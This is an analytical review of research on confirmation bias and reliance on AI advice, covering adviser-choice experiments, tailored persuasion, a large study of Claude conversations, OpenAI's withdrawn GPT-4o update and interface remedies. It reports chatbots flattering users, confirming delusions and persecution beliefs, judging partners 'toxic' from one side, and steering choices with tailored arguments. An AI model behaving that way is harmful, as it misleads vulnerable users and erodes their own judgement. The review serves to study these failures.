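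When researchers do ask first, people seem to prefer agreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people give their opinions on a topic such as space exploration, then discuss it with a version of GPT-5 randomly assigned to argue for or against. Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. But discussing a public question differs from asking for help with a dilemma, and people who are still undecided may be more willing to hear an objection.

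### Asking an adviser and letting it act

Park and colleagues then asked participants which of the same three advisers they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them on new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants. Participants could look up the advisers' earlier answers but could not see what they would say about the new tasks. This time, participants could refuse all three.

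The preference for the reasons-only adviser was weaker than in the earlier choices. The gap between this adviser and the one who matched on both decision and reasons shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the full match. Among participants who picked an adviser, about 37% chose the full match, 32% decision only and 31% reasons only (author's calculation), and none was clearly ahead.

Both the tasks and the available information changed, so the researchers are cautious about concluding that people want an adviser to challenge them when they ask for advice but to agree with them when it acts for them. If participants had earlier picked whichever recommendation they agreed with, their choices would spread out in much this way once they had no recommendations to compare.

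Participants refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The questions about consulting and acting used the same six tasks, while those about drafting used different situations. The difference between consulting and acting therefore probably reflects reluctance to hand over control.

People with clearer priorities among their values refused more often. The third of participants with the clearest priorities refused in 17% of choices about consulting and 41% of choices about drafting, compared with 5% and 16% for the third with the least clear priorities. Participants could not refuse when they first compared the advisers, so the 40% for reasons reflects which of the three they liked best, not whether they wanted any.

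These tasks were all hypothetical, and the advisers never drafted or sent anything. Participants also made no decisions about the dilemmas, so the experiment can't show whether the adviser they chose would have changed their minds.

### Arguments tailored to the person

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people in the United States with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers chose real companies that people could reasonably rank in any order, and hid their names.

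The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings. The researchers assigned these in rotation, regardless of the participant's own ranking, so any agreement was due to chance. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and circumstances, including their job, age, income and household. For example, it could present its top-ranked company as a lasting investment to someone who disliked quick profits. It used the same company facts and sequence of arguments for everyone.

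The tailored AI therefore resembled Park and colleagues' reasons-only adviser. It appealed to what the participant cared about and usually recommended a different ranking.

| Outcome | Without tailoring | With tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Share of the gap to the AI's ranking that they covered | 36% | 58% |
| Shift in willingness to invest, towards the AI's ranking (points) | 27.4 | 27.6 |
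| How far they felt the AI had influenced them (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| How right they judged its ranking to be (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Quality of its responses (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |

Tailoring roughly doubled the odds of people moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). It had no detectable effect on how they rated the AI's quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, or on their willingness to use it again.

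Tailored advice can be better because age and income affect how a person should invest. But in this experiment, the AI would have used the same personal facts to argue for any of the six rankings, so a good fit between its reasons and the participant's life was no evidence that its ranking was right.

Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, yet they still moved. Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is different from resisting it. But participants learned only afterwards that the researchers had assigned the ranking in advance. A person can see that an argument mentions her job without realising that it would have mentioned her job in support of the opposite ranking. (Every version of the AI also reminded participants that the decision was theirs, so the experiment can't show whether such reminders help.)

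The third row of the table fits less well with the claim that tailoring changed people's views. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. The researchers subtracted the change in rating for the AI's bottom company from the change for its top one. This shift was the same with and without tailoring, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 10 points (author's calculation). Perhaps tailoring mostly affected choices between companies that participants already rated about equally.

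Tailoring increased movement towards the AI's ranking by about 0.32 standard deviations. There was no detectable change in how correct people judged that ranking to be, but an increase of up to 0.28 standard deviations could have gone undetected (author's calculation). The ratings probably changed less than the rankings did, but they may also have changed.

Rahman and colleagues separately varied whether the AI's style matched the participant's personality. Participants noticed this too, but it did not reliably affect their rankings or their ratings of the AI.

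### Moving towards an AI that seems wrong

Participants whose first ranking was farther from the AI's moved more towards the AI's ranking (a correlation of 0.40) but judged it less correct (−0.23). Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that people can be sceptical of advice and still follow it. However, these participants also had more room to move, and we need to know how much of the extra movement that explains before accepting this interpretation.

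The researchers measured the distance between a participant's ranking and the AI's by adding up how many places each company would have to move for the two to match. If a participant ranks the companies B, A, C and the AI ranks them A, B, C, then A and B are each one place out, so the distance is 2. With three companies, the distance can only be 0, 2 or 4. Someone who starts 4 away can move twice as far toward the AI's ranking as someone who starts 2 away, and someone who already agrees can't move closer.

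Rahman and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each participant's movement by the starting distance, which gives a version of the weight of advice for rankings. The last two columns of the table are this report's calculations from their figures.

| Starting distance from the AI's ranking | Participants | Share of the gap covered | Average movement | Average distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
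| 0 | 35 | Not defined | About 0 | About 0 |
| 2 | 92 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 113 | 45% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Participants covered about half of the gap whether it was small or large. If everyone had covered the same share on average, the correlation between distance and movement would have been about 0.43, slightly higher than the observed one. The whole result can therefore be explained by larger gaps leaving more room to move.

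The researchers point out that distance also predicted whether participants changed their ranking at all (a correlation of 0.31), and that this outcome has no such built-in limit. But participants who already agreed with the AI had little reason to change. Only one of the 240 ended up farther from the AI's ranking, so at least 34 of the 35 who began in agreement kept their ranking. About 55% of the others changed theirs. If that rate were the same at distances of 2 and 4, the correlation would still be 0.30 (author's calculation).

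Remaining disagreement can also explain the low ratings of correctness. Participants judged the AI's ranking after the conversation, when those who had started 4 away from it were still 2.2 away on average. They had moved more than the others but still disagreed more with the AI. A person who thinks an adviser is half right may well move halfway and give it a middling rating, without going against her own judgement.

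These are averages, so some participants may have adopted a ranking they thought was wrong. Finding them would require comparing people whose initial rankings were equally far from the AI's, to see whether those who moved toward the AI's ranking rated it any higher than those who didn't.

Participants whose initial rankings were closer to the AI's also gained more confidence in their own rankings (the correlation between initial difference and confidence gain was −0.25). The students who estimated distances between capitals likewise gained more confidence when the advice was close to their own estimates.

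### When ratings and decisions point in different directions

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people may trust a system because it aligns with them, without properly assessing its advice. In the investment experiment, participants rated the AI as more correct when its ranking was closer to their own, which on its own might suggest this bias. But their rankings showed no sign of it, because they moved a similar share of the way toward the AI's ranking whether it was close to theirs or far from it.

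Rahman and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the experiment by Eder and colleagues, where participants found the AI most persuasive when it shared their opinion, even though it changed their opinion least in that case. Some of this is unavoidable, because an argument for what a person already believes easily sounds convincing but leaves little room for her opinion to change.

Conversely, a user might rate a chatbot as fair and competent whichever job it recommends, but follow it only when it recommends the one she prefers. Her ratings would then not reveal the confirmation bias in her decisions. No experiment described here shows exactly this pattern, but in the investment study greater trust did not go with greater movement. Participants who considered themselves advanced or expert investors rated the AI higher for moral trust than less experienced participants did (5.46 compared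 with 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 7), but moved less towards its ranking (0.96 compared with 1.40). The difference in movement was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes.

Asking people what they would do doesn't remove the problem, because they may be wrong about how they will respond to a good argument. Jones and colleagues had students take advice from reliable and unreliable versions of GPT-4.5, then measured how reliable the adviser seemed by asking students to predict how likely they would be to follow it in a real situation.

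People can choose an adviser without being influenced by its advice. The woman with the job offers might ask a chatbot that argues for the larger company, feel satisfied that she has heard the other side, and join the smaller one anyway. A study that recorded only which chatbot she asked would count her as open to disagreement.

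## Advice and authority in real conversations

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the decision and told participants when to consult the AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for their own reasons. They wanted to know how often a conversation could disempower someone, by which they mean leading people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

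Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, who led the project, worked at Anthropic. The other two were at the University of Toronto, and one of them also belonged to the ACS Research Group. Anthropic has an interest in how its product looks, although the findings are unfavorable to it. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private, but the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots.

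### How the researchers rated 1.5 million conversations

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used Clio, a tool in which language models sort and summarise conversations so that nobody has to read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these for three forms of possible disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe.

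A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could give the user false beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirms a delusion or claims to know what her boyfriend secretly feels. It has value judgement distortion potential if she lets the chatbot make moral judgements for her, perhaps by asking whether she is a good person and accepting the answer. It has action distortion potential if she hands over decisions or actions in which her values matter, such as what to write to a partner. All three describe possible effects on the user, whether or not they occurred.

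Opus 4.5 also rated authority projection, where the user places the AI above herself. Sharma and colleagues say this may make disempowerment more likely, but they don't treat it as a form of disempowerment. The rating rules require explicit words, such as "you know better than me". Someone who asks for help with 20 decisions doesn't count unless she also says the AI's judgement is better than hers.

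Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its own summary of the study.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

These are shares of all conversations, about 40% of which involved software. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion (about 9.5% in Anthropic's summary). The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software and for education and career. But the education and career category made up more than a third of the traffic and presumably includes a lot of coursework, so its rate is weak evidence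 about people choosing between jobs.

The woman with the job offers would probably have scored "none", or at most "mild", on every row. The five points in her list were true, and the rules don't count bad career advice as reality distortion. The rules also exclude replies that only validate a value judgement the user already holds. She had made the decision herself and never called the chatbot wiser than she was. The table therefore counts more extreme cases than hers and doesn't estimate how often people read approval into an analysis.

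### Users who treat the chatbot as entitled to decide

The summaries of severe authority projection describe users who called the AI "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some deferred to it on money and relationships as well. (A language model wrote these summaries, and the phrases in them illustrate what users typed without always quoting it.)

Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 of these conversations by the role the user gave the AI. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. In the second most common, users did the reverse of authority projection, placing themselves above the AI and making it call them "Master". Under the rules, such conversations should be rated "none". Other cases came from role-play, or from phrases like "Problem solved, my master" in computer code. Severe cases were also about twice as common as moderate ones, which is odd, and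 the rater may have reacted to the word "Master" itself.

The count includes many people who didn't think the AI was entitled to decide anything. It also leaves out everyone who defers to the AI without saying so, and there may be far more of them. I would not use it as either a minimum or a maximum for how many people defer.

### Scripts for personal messages

When users delegated actions to the chatbot, it most often supplied a complete script. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and specified the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Users asked "what should I say", replied with something like "perfect", and came back for the next message.

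These users let the AI choose rather than seeking approval for a choice they had already made, which is closer to automation bias than to confirmation bias. Deferring in this way isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who finds it hard to write to a partner may recognise a draft as what she meant. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless. The transcript shows that she accepted the draft, but usually not whether it misrepresented her.

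### Users who bring a belief and have it confirmed

Reality distortion looks much more like perceived endorsement, except that here the approval was explicit. The chatbot most often validated what the user already believed, and seldom invented facts. Most users then built on its answer. In one group, people who suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them got replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and their suspicions grew more elaborate.

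Another group believed they were cosmic beings. They treated each validation from a chatbot as independent confirmation, and often cited replies from other AI systems as further evidence. But they had typed the claim into each chatbot themselves, so the chatbots' agreement added little support for it.

Users also asked for moral verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answers. The chatbot called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side.

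### Acting on the advice and regretting it

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270) (author's calculations). It found no cases of distorted value judgements.

Some of the users with distorted beliefs had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions, and most continued to hold their beliefs. Under the rules, a firm statement of a false belief counted even if the user did nothing about it, so the 720 users include some who did not act.

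The users with distorted actions had mostly sent AI-drafted or AI-coached messages to romantic interests, former partners and family. Their regrets included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The second regret again describes automation bias, since the user had her own judgement and gave it up.

We can't infer from this how often people regret following AI advice. An action counted as distorted only if the user expressed regret or said that it didn't reflect her own judgement, so people who were happy with the message they sent are excluded. Most people who were unhappy are probably missing too, because they would have had to return to the same conversation and say so. The 270 cases are about 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential (author's calculation), but the true share who regretted what they did could be much higher.

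The transcripts also don't show what anyone would have done without the AI. Someone who regrets an AI-scripted message might have written a worse one on their own, and someone who believed in a conspiracy before opening the chat might have found support elsewhere. An experiment can compare users with a control group, but this research had none.

### Thumbs up and the rise during 2025

To study ratings and changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The researchers report the same pattern in every subject, so the difference is not only due to people rating personal conversations higher than failed code.

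This fits the experiments in which participants preferred a chatbot that took their side. But users rate a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. A user may also press thumbs up for another reason, such as a script that saved her an hour.

Ratings were below average when users had acted and regretted it, as expected from how the rules defined those cases, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. A developer who relied on these ratings would therefore learn about some of the actions users regretted but few of the false beliefs.

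The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It rose partly because more of the conversations concerned personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase took several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. People may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. A more sycophantic model is an unlikely explanation if Anthropic is right that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

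### Whether the automated ratings are right

The researchers checked Opus 4.5 against one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The two gave the same rating 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. A one-level disagreement can still matter, because moderate and severe are one level apart and the headline rates depend on that distinction.

The rarity of severe cases makes this worse. Opus 4.5 rated 110,233 conversations and found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140. If it had wrongly given that rating to just 1% of them, there would be about 1,100 errors (author's calculation). A check of 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%, or even 5%. The first filter also discarded real cases, removing about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential in a separate test.

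The rater also came from the same model family as the chatbot it was rating, so it may make the same mistakes. If Claude tends to miss the point at which support becomes validation, Opus 4.5 could miss it too when rating the transcript. I think Sharma and colleagues are right to say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. The summaries are good evidence that these patterns exist, but the "1 in 1,300" figure could be off by a large factor.

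In a related experiment, Opus 4.5 judged whether single replies were disempowering. The researchers noticed that it sometimes rated one reply as less disempowering than another with identical advice because the first acknowledged the user's authority with a phrase like "but you know best".

That experiment tested whether training could encourage disempowering replies. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They then generated 32 replies to each and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the replies it rated highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the rest, so this preference model did little to encourage or prevent such replies.

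### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version validated users too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

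During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The Claude ratings make this plausible. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing each change separately for its effect on sycophancy.

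The company's tests missed the problem for different reasons:

- Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The trial had the same weakness as judging an adviser by how often it agrees. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the behaviour contradicted the company's written rules for its models.

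OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality, which could help or could let people choose a more agreeable one.

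In the longer account, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It would also give more weight to expert testers, let some users volunteer to try models early, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI admitted that personal advice had not been a primary focus, although many people had begun to use ChatGPT for it, and said that this use would become a larger part of its safety work.

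Neither statement covers how often the withdrawn model endorsed a bad decision or how many people acted on its advice. The episode is good evidence that a developer can release a sycophantic model while its user trials look favourable. The new tests may catch the next such model, but they score what a model writes, so a list of five true points would pass even if a user took it as approval.

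## Changes to timing, evidence and number of advisers

Besides testing what a model writes, developers could change when users see an analysis, which evidence it contains, or how many AIs advise them. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on tasks with a known answer. The changes that protected people from bad advice often also kept them from using some good advice.

### Judging before seeing the advice

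If people follow machines too readily, having them decide before they see the machine's recommendation seems sensible. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal et al., 2024) tested this with invented criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read three cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed either to guilt or to innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, matching the statements in two cases and contradicting them in the third.

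One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other judged it afterwards. In another step, both groups saw the rating on the screen and could confirm it or change it to high, medium or low.

When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its rating gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. This gap shows how much harm the wrong rating did, but not whether judging first protects people from it, because the first group had not yet seen the rating. Once the first group had seen it and had to confirm or change their answers, only 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. The 95% confidence interval for that 9-point difference runs from about −6 to 25 points (author's calculation).

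Only 10 of the 74 participants who judged first and 15 of the 76 who judged afterwards adopted the wrong verdict. There were only three possible answers, so 32 people in the first group and 35 in the second must have chosen "medium". The researchers counted that as an error, but it may also be a fair response from someone who has twice seen the AI agree with the witnesses and now sees it contradict them.

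The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. Wrong ratings moved people's judgements about 10 points towards the AI. After both groups had seen the ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who had not. Agudo and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Green and Chen and by Buçinca and colleagues in which judging first helped, so the order may matter in some tasks. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, an accurate first judgement gave people little protection once they saw the wrong advice.

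### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, the AI should then warn them of possible mistakes, and a third party should settle disagreements. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the first two steps. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

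In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer beside some pairs and had to press a key to see it for others. They pressed the key 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy barely changed. When the AI was right, having to ask lowered the odds of a correct answer by 13%, a borderline result. When the AI was wrong, having to ask raised the odds by about 40%, but this could be chance because there were few such pairs. People also followed the advice more when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure, so someone who is confidently wrong may never ask.

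In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from their own. They could then change their answer. The table converts the researchers' percentages into errors per 1,000 pairs.

| | Advice beside the faces | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, AI right | 56 | 40 |
| Participant and AI both wrong | 21 | 28 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

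Kokje and colleagues report that the second design reduced overreliance, because people followed wrong advice they had seen on only 9 pairs per 1,000, compared with 21 when the advice was shown from the start. But the 9 excludes another 19 pairs per 1,000 on which participants made the AI's mistake before seeing any advice, and the software then showed them nothing, so the mistake stood. The 21 includes pairs like these, since people who see the advice from the start would make some of the same mistakes without it. The fair comparison is 28 with 21, which favours showing the advice from the start.

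The researchers blame the unflagged shared errors for this result, but their figures suggest that the extra errors came from people who gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, participants' first answers were right 74% of the time, but this fell to 62% after they had seen its objections (the percentages are the author's own calculation). People who saw the advice beside the faces were right 72% of the time, so wrong advice did them little harm.

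The objections also led participants to correct more of their own mistakes, so the total fell slightly, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. In this experiment, asking for a first answer made participants end up with the AI's answer more often, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Participants knew that the AI's answer would appear only if it differed from theirs, so they could infer from a blank screen that it agreed. They could take that as approval. The researchers asked for confidence ratings only after disagreements, so they can't tell whether participants felt more confident when nothing appeared.

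### What a first judgement protects

If someone forms her judgement before seeing an AI's advice, that judgement is independent of the AI's. The AI's answer is also independent of her judgement if she writes her choice in a notebook, but not if she types it into the chat, where the AI can read it.

But recording a judgement also gives people a position to confirm with later evidence, and commitment tends to strengthen confirmation bias, as Kappes and colleagues noted. The face-matching participants could change their recorded judgements and kept a little over half of those that were contradicted, which could reflect either stubbornness or good sense.

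A possible compromise is to record priorities instead of a choice before reading any AI analysis. The woman with the job offers could write down how much she cares about pay, free time and promotion. This would give her a standard that the AI had not influenced, without committing her to an offer she might then defend. However, she already has a favourite, and none of the experiments described here tests this approach.

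Another option is to bring the AI in before the user has a view. Kamada, Takahashi and colleagues suggest in *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI on Decision-Making* that this may reduce confirmation bias. They asked 12 students to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with ChatGPT. The students were right 54.2% of the time alone and 53.3% with ChatGPT, a difference of one decision in 120. The few who did better than both their own first answers and ChatGPT's often used ChatGPT to understand the problem, for instance by asking for background information.

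This is a reason to run an experiment, but weak evidence for the suggestion. The students chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked about the background may already have been more careful. All the students had also made a first decision before they opened the chat, so none of them used AI from the beginning.

Teaching users to write better prompts may not reduce confirmation bias, though it would be easier than redesigning the order of events. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which neither guidance on prompting nor interaction with an AI had a significant effect on the bias. It remained strong in participants' overall beliefs, even though the AI was better than the human groups at identifying credible information. The summary gives no effect sizes, and a small study could miss a modest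 benefit.

### Asking several AIs

A user who worries that one chatbot is flattering her might ask three chatbots instead. *More Isn't Always Better* tested panels of one, three and five AIs with 348 people in Japan. Participants predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They answered, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

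Advice from three AIs improved accuracy more than advice from one on two of the tasks. Accuracy was about 74% with three AIs and 71% with one on the income task, and 68% and 64% on the dating task. Advice from five AIs brought no further gain.

A unanimous panel of three AIs raised confidence on the income task from 3.90 to 4.41, on a scale from 0 to 6, and a split panel lowered it from 3.47 to 3.26. Participants also followed a unanimous panel more often than a split one, whether it was right or wrong. When all three AIs contradicted a wrong answer, participants switched 90% of the time, compared with 46% when only two did. When all three contradicted a right answer, participants kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one AI agreed with them.

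The AIs' own answers, not the researchers, determined which cases split a panel, and the split cases were probably harder. On the income task, participants were already less confident about these cases before they saw any advice (3.47 compared with 3.90), so some of the difference in what they did afterwards may come from the cases rather than the disagreement.

How much a unanimous panel should count depends on whether its members judge independently. The table gives the author's own figures for three AIs that are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. In the middle row, all three repeat a single answer half the time and judge independently the other half.

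| | How often all three agree | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 93% |
| Repeat one answer half the time | 69% | 76% |
| Always repeat one answer | 100% | 70% |

The panels in the experiment fell somewhere between the first row and the last. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees came from one random forest, a method that builds many trees from random samples of the same data. The sampling gave them different reasons and some different errors, but they were all trained on the same 500 cases. A majority of five independent AIs would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a majority of three. Overlapping errors would shrink that gain and could help explain why five AIs did no better than three. The researchers instead suggest that participants found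 close splits confusing.

People may also undervalue a split panel. If the AIs are independent and equally accurate, opposing votes cancel out, so a two-to-one split provides as much evidence as a single AI's opinion. Yet on the dating task, a single AI raised average confidence from 3.50 to 3.81, while a split panel of three lowered it from 3.58 to 3.36. Harder cases could again explain part of this difference.

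In panels of five AIs, one dissenter was enough to make people more cautious about following the majority. On the reoffending task, participants switched to the majority's answer 67% of the time when all five AIs agreed and 38% when one disagreed. Dissent also made them less willing to follow a majority that was right (35%, compared with 68% when all five agreed), so it reduced their reliance on good advice as well as bad.

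Three chatbots from different companies might have more varied weaknesses than three trees from one forest. But they may have learned from much of the same text, and if the woman tells each of them which job she prefers, her preference could influence all three replies. Three favourable replies would then be much weaker evidence than three independent opinions. Some of the Claude users described earlier overlooked this when they cited several chatbots in support of one belief. Leaving her preference out of every request would remove its influence, but the chatbots might still share training text.

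### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, criticized most decision tools for recommending an answer and then defending it, which leaves the user able only to react. His alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and recommends none. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) illustrates it with a system for assessing a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions and lists the evidence for and against a few plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls tools of this kind "pre-conclusive" because people use them while they are still reasoning and draw the conclusion themselves.

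The woman with the job offers needed something like this. An evaluative tool would have covered the larger company and the drawbacks of the smaller one, making the sampling problem in her one-sided list much less severe. Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study offers some support, because people's later beliefs depended less on their earlier ones when everyone searched for benefits and risks together.

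A different remedy is to argue against whatever the user prefers. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes one design that sets out the features for and against every answer and another that lists only the features against the user's own answer. The second may tell her something new. But like the disconfirming chatbot in the number puzzle, it selects evidence according to what she said, and it could list five drawbacks of whichever job she preferred.

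*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) directly compares evidence with recommendations. In the experiment, 290 people in Britain judged whether a theme was present in a text and picked out the words that supported their answer. They worked without AI or received a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with other interpretations to explore, or evidence and uncertainty to explore without a recommendation.

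The researchers measured more than accuracy, because two people can be about equally accurate and make different errors. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells "present" from "absent" (sensitivity, or *d′*) from how readily she says "present" (the criterion, or *c*). If *H* is the share of real themes she finds, *F* is the share of absent themes she reports, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations:

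*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Suppose one person reports a theme in 80% of the texts that contain it and 20% of those that don't, while another reports it in 90% and 34%. Both have a sensitivity of 1.68, and if half of the texts contain the theme, they are right 80% and 78% of the time. But the first has a criterion of 0 and the second has one of −0.44, so the second leans towards saying the theme is present. As its title suggests, the study seems to have found differences in criterion and not in overall performance. If so, removing the recommendation can't be relied on to make people more accurate, and a comparison of accuracy alone would miss the change in how readily they report a theme.

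Evaluative AI also has drawbacks. Reading evidence on every option takes time, which matters in emergencies like those studied in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, where 35 clinicians had to decide against a countdown whether patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. If the AI is much more accurate than the user, evaluative AI withholds the most useful thing it could offer, a recommendation. A balanced layout can also mislead. If eight facts favour one job and two favour the other, a table with two on each side makes the choice look closer than it is. The layout doesn't prevent confirmation bias either, because a reader can still give more weight to the evidence for the job she already prefers.

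The field has more proposals than results so far. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build evaluative AI systems on computational argumentation, in which software represents claims and the arguments for and against them. Their position paper sets out a research agenda.

### When reasons help people find errors

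Reasons for a single recommendation can help too, at least when people can check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their confidence about the same. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

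The result was different for verbal reasoning. Another 80 people answered ten questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI that was right on six of them.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
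| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations had the best results in every column, so here better protection from bad advice did not come with less use of good advice. Perhaps people can spot a flaw in a verbal argument by reading it, but find it hard to check an explanation of a visual pattern against the pattern itself. With only 20 people per group, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

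Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. A user choosing between two jobs is also in a weaker position than someone taking a logic test, because she can check whether an argument is coherent but can't tell from the reply which facts the chatbot left out.

### Labels that show how sure the AI is

An AI could instead mark its weaker recommendations so that users know when to doubt them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, about twice as often as people who worked alone in a pilot study.

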